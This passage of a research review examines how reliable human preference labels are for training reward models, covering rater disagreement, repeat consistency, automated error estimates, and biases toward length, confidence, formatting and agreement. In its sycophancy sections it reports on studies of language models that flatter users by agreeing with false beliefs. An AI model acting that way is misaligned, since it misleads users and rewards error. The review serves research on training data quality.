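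Earlier datasets in the same series show how much cleaning affects agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after human reviewers had checked every rating at least twice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reached 0.843 by removing outlying ratings, and 0.878 by also removing ties. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead kept all the HelpSteer2 ratings, including those on pairs that the published dataset leaves out. After converting the scores to preferences, they got a κ of 0.389 on HelpSteer2, and 0.268 on MultiPref, where two experts and two crowd workers labelled each pair. Filtering may well remove errors, but it also removes pairs on which people have good reason to differ.

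### Repeats and checkable answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer for 51 pairs, or 68%. If each choice is an independent draw with a single flip rate, the agreement formula gives a flip rate of 20%.

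This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people and counts a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" as inconsistent. But each participant judged answers to their own questions, so differences of taste between people can't explain the changes.

Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, rather than choosing the better one. Their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order, but they agreed only weakly with each other, with an α of 0.373 for overall similarity. Each person apparently applied their own consistent standard. If preference raters behave the same way, they will look reliable when judged by repeated comparisons and careless when judged by their agreement with others, and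 either impression may be wrong.

There is less evidence on correctness. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared the final answers from pairs of conversations about the same question. They rated the answers equally good in 39 of the 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, with a confidence interval from 59% to 82%). A language model assigned the scores, so some of the 16 mismatches may be scoring errors. If the interface had not allowed ties, people would have had to pick a winner in the 39 tied comparisons, and those choices would have meant very little.

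### Do hard comparisons produce more errors?

Developers have long suspected that raters err more on hard comparisons. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of *Secrets of RLHF*, attributes part of the noise to answers that crowd workers can hardly tell apart, citing Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper.

The repeat test gives some support to the idea that raters err more on hard comparisons. Participants who had called an answer "much better" chose it again three days later 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With only 46 and 29 comparisons, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

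De Langis and colleagues tracked how 300 raters read by blurring the text and recording the mouse movements they made to reveal the words. Raters who disagreed with each other were more likely to have switched back and forth between the two answers, and they read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Raters who re-read an answer, however, agreed more often. The switching and slower reading fit the idea that hard choices cause errors, but the differences are small, and a rater may hesitate over taste as well as quality. Raters also did not re-read more when the two answers were close in meaning.

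The recordings also show that raters often skipped the end of an answer, especially of the one they rejected. If the last paragraph contains a serious mistake or an essential warning, all three raters may miss it and agree on the worse answer. Raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words), so agreement can't be used to tell whether raters skipped something.

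If people take longer over hard choices, response times could be an easy way to gauge difficulty. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that can use them this way. They warn that response times are noisy because some people work faster than others and some tasks are more complex, so the method can limit its comparisons to times from the same rater. However, they tested this on simulated times, and used agreement between raters instead when they trained on real text. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people checked annotations suggested by an AI against source material, time did not separate right answers from wrong ones, as people spent an average of 55 seconds on both.

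We can't tell from published agreement figures whether expertise helps with technical questions, though it ought to. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software. Agreement (κ) was 0.894 for the science raters, 0.897 for the code raters and 0.896 for the general pool. But the groups rated different questions, and the filtering would have hidden most of any difference between the raters.

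Fatigue is another plausible cause of errors. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), two of three annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row over seven batches of sentiment labelling, and their long runs became more frequent in the batches where agreement fell fastest. If the two answers in each preference pair appear in random order, a tired rater who keeps clicking the left-hand one adds only random flips. Fatigue would do more lasting damage if it made raters rely on length or tone instead of reading the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the similar possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically, and proposes a way to audit for it.

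One result conflicts with the idea that raters err more on hard comparisons. *STATe-of-Thoughts* sorted pairs of arguments by the gap between a language model's ratings of them. Human raters agreed 58.4% of the time on pairs with a small gap, 51.5% with a medium gap and 58.3% with a large one. Perhaps the model's ratings did not match the differences the raters saw, or perhaps persuasiveness is so personal that raters agree little whatever the gap. Either way, using the model's scores to predict where these raters would disagree would have worked no better than chance.

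### When reward models contradict the labels

*Secrets of RLHF* is often the starting point for work on wrong labels in HH-RLHF because it tried to identify them individually. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's and averaged this gap over the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even though they were trained to do the opposite.

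The team then sorted the pairs by this gap and trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than guessing on held-out human labels, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. But when the team flipped the labels of the lowest 20%, models trained on those pairs performed about as well as models trained on normal data.

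In the lowest 20% of pairs, the models scored the rejected answer clearly higher than the chosen one. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one." and the rejected answer is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap is −5.86. The paper describes these pairs as having the weakest "preference strength", but the close calls, with gaps near zero, are in the next 20%. In the paper's example of a close call, a user wants a running routine, and both answers only ask what kind.

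To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. The 54.4% agreement is what we would expect if raters err more on hard comparisons, but we would see the same result if the raters had chosen well and GPT-4 had guessed.

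The lowest figure is good evidence that many of those labels are wrong, but it does not show that raters usually err on such pairs, because each pair was placed in the lowest group on the basis of a single label. If raters get an obvious comparison right nine times in ten, the occasional wrong label will strongly contradict the models and put the pair in that group. The group can therefore contain both easy pairs that happened to be mislabeled and pairs that most raters get wrong, and one label per pair is not enough to tell them apart.

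GPT-4 is also a debatable reference. When Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset with the lowest 10% of labels flipped, accuracy was more stable and the model did better on GPT-4's labels, but the uncorrected model reached a higher peak accuracy on the original human labels. They attribute this to the uncorrected model having learned the raters' errors. It would also happen if GPT-4 and the raters judged answers by different criteria.

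Correcting labels by flipping them evidently helped much more with harmlessness than with helpfulness. GPT-4-turbo preferred the model trained with RLHF on flipped labels to an ordinary RLHF model on 66 of 100 harmful prompts, and preferred the ordinary model on 10. On ordinary requests for help, each model won 20 times and the rest were ties. Human evaluators had agreed with GPT-4 on 91% of comparisons in a related test, so these results probably don't just reflect GPT-4's own taste.

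### The Cleanlab estimates

Other estimates come from Cleanlab, a software tool that searches datasets for mislabelled items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* applied it to five preference datasets, and uses such estimates to decide how much data its own training method, SelectiveRM, should ignore:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
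| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |

The way the tool works makes it doubtful that these figures are error rates. If they were, HH-RLHF's raters would have erred eleven times as often as HelpSteer's.

Cleanlab uses confident learning (Northcutt et al., 2021). The user trains a classifier on the noisy labels, with cross-validation so that it predicts each item's label without having trained on that item. For each class, Cleanlab averages the predicted probability of that class over the items with that label. If an item is labelled "bad" but its predicted probability of "good" is at least the average for items labelled "good", Cleanlab counts the label as a probable error. It uses these counts to estimate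 how many labels are wrong and to flag the most suspicious ones.

SelectiveRM scores one answer at a time, and the HH-RLHF items in the table seem to be single answers too, since there are roughly twice as many of them as the dataset's 170,000 or so comparisons. If each pair became two items, the chosen answer got a good label and the rejected answer a bad one. But "chosen" only means better than the other answer. The same mediocre answer can be chosen over a poor one or rejected in favor of an excellent one, so a classifier cannot determine its label from that answer alone.

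This can produce an estimated error rate of one in six even when raters never err. Suppose every pair consists of two answers drawn at random from the same range of quality, so that an answer better than 70% of the others has a 70% chance of being chosen. A classifier with perfect knowledge of quality would predict exactly that probability. Its average confidence would be two thirds for each class, from which the rule above gives an error rate of one in six. The estimate rises further if the two answers in a pair tend to be equally good, because one answer is then less informative about which of them won. If the classifier learns nothing, the estimate approaches 50%, which is close to the figure for SHP, a dataset of preferences from online forums.

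HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately, so its labels describe single answers. The contrast with HH-RLHF may therefore reflect the kind of label more than the care of the raters. HH-RLHF's 38.97% is the rate at which labels conflicted with a classifier, so it measures something different from the 37% of pairs on which Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers disagreed.

Low estimates are no more reassuring, because the classifier learns from the same labels it checks. If raters regularly choose long, confident answers that are wrong, the classifier learns to predict that choice. In the Great Wall example, it would predict that the long answer wins, so the mistaken labels would match its prediction and the tool would be more likely to flag the raters who correctly chose the short answer. Averaging ten reward models, as in *Secrets of RLHF*, removes random differences caused by training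 order, but it does not remove this bias, because all ten models learn it.

### Disagreement without error

Zhang and colleagues dispute the assumption made so far that when two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. They looked for pairs on which raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. After studying 100 examples from each dataset, they listed ten causes of disagreement, and three of the researchers then assigned causes to another 50 examples from each.

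Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and people differed over which they wanted. Ambiguous requests contributed to 20% of cases in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. When told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and the other produced a command prompt, and the user could have meant either. Format, complexity and literary taste also divided raters, as did refusals in MultiPref. Mistakes in the answers contributed to only 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Many cases had several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

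Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than error. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the amount of disagreement, because they inferred the causes by reading the answers and agreed only moderately among themselves (κ of 0.58 to 0.59). "Length" in particular could cover both a rater who wants a thorough answer and one who assumes that a thorough-looking answer must be correct.

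To test their objection that some labels express no preference at all, Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people scored similar items consistently. They used two datasets with scores out of 100. People score a model's answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The team looked for cases where the same person had scored two very similar items, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. Scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

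In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person gave different scores to exactly the same answer to the same prompt. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference, because the content gave no basis for one. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a judgement on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The team attributed four cases to misreading or confusion and one to a real but unsettled view. These shares do not describe raters in general, since the team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. A drop from 87 to 54 also may not change which of two answers a person prefers.

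Wording also affected scores. PluriHarms identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters are more lenient. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, averaging will not cancel their errors. But the scale may produce part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however poor their judgement. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour strict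 raters without necessarily making the verdicts more accurate. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves reward models.

Part of the noise account holds despite both objections. Differences in values between people do not explain why one person prefers one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday, and a false date is not a matter of taste. The equations for noisy labels also still apply if the true probability is defined as the share of informed users who would prefer an answer. But a minority vote is not necessarily a wrong label. If 40% of informed users want the short answer about necklaces, a 60–40 split among raters may contain no errors. On a question of fact, the same split means that either 40% or 60% of the labels are wrong, depending on which answer is true.

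Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that disagreement can reveal little of the error in raters' judgments. The disagreements they linked to mistakes in the answers make up between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. That share excludes slips of attention and every pair on which all the raters made the same mistake.

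## Do raters favour longer, more confident or more persuasive answers?

Raters choose longer answers somewhat more often than shorter ones, and in many datasets they also favour answers that are direct, neatly formatted and agreeable. These preferences are not necessarily errors, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for, and an answer may sound confident because it is right. A preference is a bias to the extent that it persists when the two answers are equally good.

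In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI graders tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But the answers came from two models, and although one wrote more than twice as much as the other, their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). The graders rewarded answers for meeting more of the marking criteria, which usually takes more words. Preference raters often aren't given such criteria, so people may behave differently.

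### What each kind of study can establish

A correlation between length and choice is the weakest evidence of bias, because it doesn't separate bias from real differences in quality. Regression is better because it compares answers that are alike in other measured respects, such as relevance, but unmeasured differences in quality can still look like bias. Regression can also hide bias if length makes raters believe that an answer is accurate, because controlling for perceived accuracy then removes the effect the researcher is looking for.

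Editing an answer gives stronger evidence. If a researcher makes the tone more confident without changing the content, any change in raters' choices must come from the tone. In practice, rewriting nearly always changes the content a little, and some users may really prefer the new style. Pairs with a known error avoid both problems because they measure the flip rate directly. But researchers have to construct these pairs, and may make them harder or easier than the ones raters normally see.

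It also matters whether a bias changes which answer most raters choose. Suppose a feature such as length raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%, all else being equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, that feature adds log(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24, to the answer's reward. If raters would otherwise choose the better answer 75% of the time and only the worse answer has the feature, the bias lowers that to 70%. The majority choice changes only if the better answer would otherwise have won less than 56% of the votes, but the reward model still learns to give every answer with the feature a small bonus.

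If raters choose the worse answer more than half the time across a set of pairs, most raters must prefer the worse answer on at least some of those pairs. There may also be such pairs when the average error rate is below half.

### Length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF is correlated with longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated this correlation, and later papers cite it as finding that models trained to imitate human judgements favour longer answers. The correlation can be modest in the human choices themselves. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were slightly longer on average than rejected ones, but their lengths overlapped too much for length alone to distinguish them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

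Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran a more careful regression on PRISM, in which 1,396 people scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt. They controlled for the prompt, the model, the answer's position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. This was the strongest association of the twelve, ahead of relevance to the prompt at 3.69 points, but it is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between a person's highest and lowest scores for the same prompt. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the association with length fell to 1.84 points. Half of the answers in the dataset had 57 words or fewer, so a longer answer was often still only one paragraph.

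People judged longer answers to be more factual, but their judgments had almost no association with the density of names and numbers, a rough measure of factual content. This is consistent with people taking length as a sign of knowledge, though longer answers may also have been more informative in ways that this measure misses.

Some of the preference for longer answers is a matter of taste. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. The regression shows a shift in ratings, but it can't identify pairs where most raters preferred the worse answer, because it has no independent measure of which answer was better.

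*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinical answers and found that the preferred ones were longer. They also tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a marking scheme, whether the case descriptions were short or long. If length mattered only because longer answers were more complete, one would expect safety scores to rise with preference, or at least not to fall. But this is a correlation, and raters can have good reasons to reject a safe answer, for example because it is vague about everything else.

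The most informative experiment on length is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising an indemnification clause, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In 1,530 comparisons, 51 experienced lawyers chose the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so always picking the longer document would have matched the intended ranking far more often than the lawyers did.

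To separate length from quality, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. Over 300 repeated comparisons, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues then assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage of better work and L the advantage of length, both in percentage points, then

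50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3, so about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share, attributed to quality, runs from 6% to 57%. Yang and colleagues caution against reading the 66% as bias. A longer document may contain more useful analysis, and writing to a target word count can change a document's quality in other ways.

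If we nevertheless take the intended quality as the reference judgement, the experiment gives rough values for both flip rates. Let label 1 mean that the longer document is better. The lawyers chose the worse document 30% of the time when the longer one was better (ρ₁ = 0.30) and 56% of the time when the shorter one was better (ρ₀ = 0.56). Because the second rate is above 50%, some of the pairs with a better short document would be majority-wrong.

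This is the closest any of the length studies comes to showing majority-wrong pairs, but the evidence is weak. With 300 judgements, the sampling error is nearly six percentage points either way, and it is larger after accounting for only 12 people having made them, so the true figure could be below half. Two lawyers almost never judged the same pair, so it is impossible to identify which pairs were majority-wrong. The reference is also open to doubt. When lawyers scored the documents against marking schemes written by experts, their scores favoured the document intended to be better only 54.2% of the time. Either the schemes missed what made the better documents better, or the documents did not differ much in quality.

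The size of the length difference hardly mattered in the original comparisons, which fits a bias towards length better than a liking for extra analysis. Lawyers chose the better-made document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences (at most 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (at least 962 words). Useful analysis should count for more when there is more of it, but a quick impression that one document looks more thorough need not get stronger as the length difference grows. The lawyers spent a median of under two minutes on each comparison, and Yang and colleagues suggest that some of that speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

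Researchers can't determine whether raters are biased towards longer answers by asking another model which answer is better. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 comparisons, and in 248 of those it picked the longer answer where people had picked the concise one. A researcher who used GPT-4o as the reference would count those 248 human choices as errors and would probably underestimate any human bias towards length.

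### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues tested confidence by changing the instructions to five language models. In one version, a hidden instruction told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively. In another, it told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Paid raters then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the three authors carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

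| Style of answer | Raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the authors found the reverse. Even if every error they marked was real, the raters caught only about one in eleven of the errors in the assertive answers, one in five in the ordinary ones and just over half in the cautious ones. Their instructions had asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Varying the complexity of the language in the same way made no significant difference to how many errors the raters reported.

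Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The samples are also small. Spreading 300 answers over five styles leaves about 60 for each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight answers. But the raters' failure to notice errors in assertive answers is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

The raters marked errors in each answer separately, so the experiment does not show how many pairs would be majority-wrong. A missed error matters only if noticing it would have changed the rater's choice, and factual errors seem to matter little to raters. Earlier in the same study, one group of raters scored answers for overall quality while another looked for errors. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did. More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores,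 with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, because a good answer may come across as assertive.

Larger datasets give this result mixed support. In the PRISM regression, phrases that express caution had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points per standard deviation). But that regression counted set phrases, whereas the models in the experiment changed the tone of the whole answer. The PRISM ratings also measured how much people liked an answer, not whether they noticed its mistakes, so both results can be right.

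### Formatting, directness and refusals

Studies of length or confidence cover only the features that researchers thought to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets without choosing the features in advance. They represented the difference between the two answers in each pair as a list of numbers and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists down into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, for example "uses emojis". They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for the difference in length.

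Raters across the datasets preferred structured formatting and direct answers that stay on topic. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Writing in plain paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. The preference for formatting is at least partly taste, because Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs, but it could also be partly a bias towards answers that look organised.

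Most other preferences varied with the setting. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Giving a definitive answer raised the chance of winning by 8 points on Reddit, while asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points in PRISM, where many conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on those labels will learn to avoid sounding uncertain. But the raters may have been right in most cases, since deflecting a question is usually worse than answering it.

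Similarly, a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The raters had good reason to reject those answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant. A feature can therefore predict raters' choices without misleading them. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so its results cannot show that raters were wrong about a fact.

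Chatbot Arena pairs that include a refusal are the clearest candidates for pairs that most voters judged wrongly. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model correctly refused a harmful request while the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Most voters were wrong on these pairs by the standard of a developer's safety policy, but perhaps not by their own considered judgement, because people usually want what they ask for.

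A reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes learned the voters' preference so well that it chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions on the RewardBench 2 test, where guessing would have scored 25%. After Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%. But this aversion does not appear in every dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that refusals hardly distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones, and in HH-RLHF raters preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests.

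*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, warns that preferences for a style are hard to separate from what users want. It says many such effects reflect tendencies of human judgement "rather than annotation errors". But if error is measured against informed judgement, an effect can be both a human tendency and an error. For example, the paper notes that a model that responds faster may seem more reliable. A reward model is not given response times, but if the faster models share a recognisable style, it can learn to favour that style instead.

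### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. A regression on these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

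Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which is enough to change the winner only in close comparisons. Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right, and the analysis did not check whether this was the case.

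In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In all three datasets, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For inappropriate agreement, the differences shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points respectively. The researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

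The small differences partly reflect how rarely the two answers differed. In 80% to 87% of pairs, both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so the raters had no choice to make on that score. The remaining pairs look different:

| Dataset | Only the chosen answer agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected answer did | Share won by the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
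| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

For agreement of any kind, the same calculation gives 59%, 59% and 52%. When raters had a choice, they favoured the more agreeable answer almost as often when agreement was inappropriate as overall. The data therefore support the paper's claim that inappropriate agreement accounts for few of the choices in these datasets, but provide little evidence that raters resist inappropriate agreement when they see it.

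A share above half would imply majority-wrong pairs if the agreeing answer were always worse. But an answer that wrongly endorses one claim can still be more useful overall, and the comparison does not control for other qualities. The grading is also uncertain. Three different AI graders agreed only moderately on which answers were inappropriate (κ between 0.39 and 0.52), although all three rated chosen answers as more agreeable on average in every dataset.

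The averages also hide large differences between situations. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, HH-RLHF raters favoured it by 3.4, and Community Alignment raters leaned slightly the other way. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, whereas HH-RLHF's paid raters only imagined having written the request, so the voters had more reason to enjoy being told they were right. Yet when an Arena user made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, voters leaned against the more agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found more flattery and validation in preferred answers across four datasets, though the differences were again small.

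Only a test with known errors can show directly how often raters prefer an answer that wrongly agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One answer agreed convincingly with the user, and the other corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. To make the false answers persuasive, the team generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They had not stated the misconception themselves, so they had no personal stake in the flattery.

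The crowd workers tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. This is encouraging about raters' judgement in general, because the false answers were more persuasive than most in ordinary data. Each pair received five votes, so the results can reveal pairs where most raters chose the false answer, which are most likely among the hardest misconceptions. The results don't show how common such pairs are in real preference data, because the team chose both the misconceptions and the answers.

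The truthful answers in that test also came with an explanation. Sharma and colleagues wrote a second set that only corrected the user, much like the one-line answer in the Great Wall example, and scored them with the preference model used to train Claude 2. The model scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The model was trained partly on human judgements of helpfulness, but the crowd workers never saw the bare corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether most people would also prefer the falsehood.

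## Can error rates be worked out from one label per comparison?

One label per comparison is not enough to work out how often raters err, unless one assumes something about the raters. Unlimited labels of this kind would show exactly how often raters choose each answer, but many combinations of answer quality and rater error would produce the same frequencies.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) apply this idea to noisy labels in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. For an item x, the unknowns are the true probability and the transition matrix T(x). They are identifiable if any two different sets of values would produce different observations. Small samples are a separate problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for data that leave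 a quantity undetermined, explains that researchers study identification by assuming they know the distribution behind the data exactly.

### Three unknowns and one equation

Each preference pair has three unknown numbers: the true probability that the first answer is better, and the flip rates ρ₁ and ρ₀. The labels can give only one number, the observed probability of choosing the first answer. A single label is just a 1 or a 0, so even that probability has to be estimated from other pairs.

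Liu and colleagues give an example with an observed probability of 0.7. The first answer may be certainly better, with raters flipping 30% of the labels. Or its true probability may be 0.7, with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.233, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 is also 0.7. It is easy to add more extreme cases:

| True probability | ρ₁ | ρ₀ | Observed probability | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
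| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% |

In every row the two flip rates sum to less than one, so every row satisfies the usual assumption that labels carry some information. That assumption does rule out a true probability of 0.3 with flip rates of 0.767 and 0.9, which also gives 0.7 but describes raters who mostly choose the opposite of what they should. Swapping the meanings of the two true labels always produces a counterpart like this. Liu and colleagues set this ambiguity aside by asking only for identification "up to label permutation", and they prove that three independent labels on the same item are then enough.

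### Bias or quality?

If raters had no biases, we could infer the rewards from their choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and see everything relevant, their choice probabilities determine which behaviour is best. The reward gap is then the log-odds of the preference, so a 65% preference implies a gap of log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.

Now suppose that raters also give each answer a bonus k for every hundred words. Then

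P(a preferred to b) = σ([r(a) + k × length(a)] − [r(b) + k × length(b)])

Each expression in square brackets is itself a possible reward. Biased raters whose real reward is r therefore make exactly the same choices as unbiased raters whose reward is r + k × length. If raters choose the longer answer in a pair 65% of the time, quality and bias must add up to 0.62, but they can do so in any proportion:

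| Quality gap in favour of the longer answer | Bonus for its extra length | How often unbiased raters would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 65% |
| 0 | 0.62 | 50% |
| −0.40 | 1.02 | 40% |

In the first case the raters are right to favour the longer answer, in the second the answers are equally good, and in the third the shorter one is better. A reward model learns a gap of 0.62 in all three. The same ambiguity arises when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses reward models that overrate length. The paper acknowledges that the raters themselves may have a baseline preference for longer answers.

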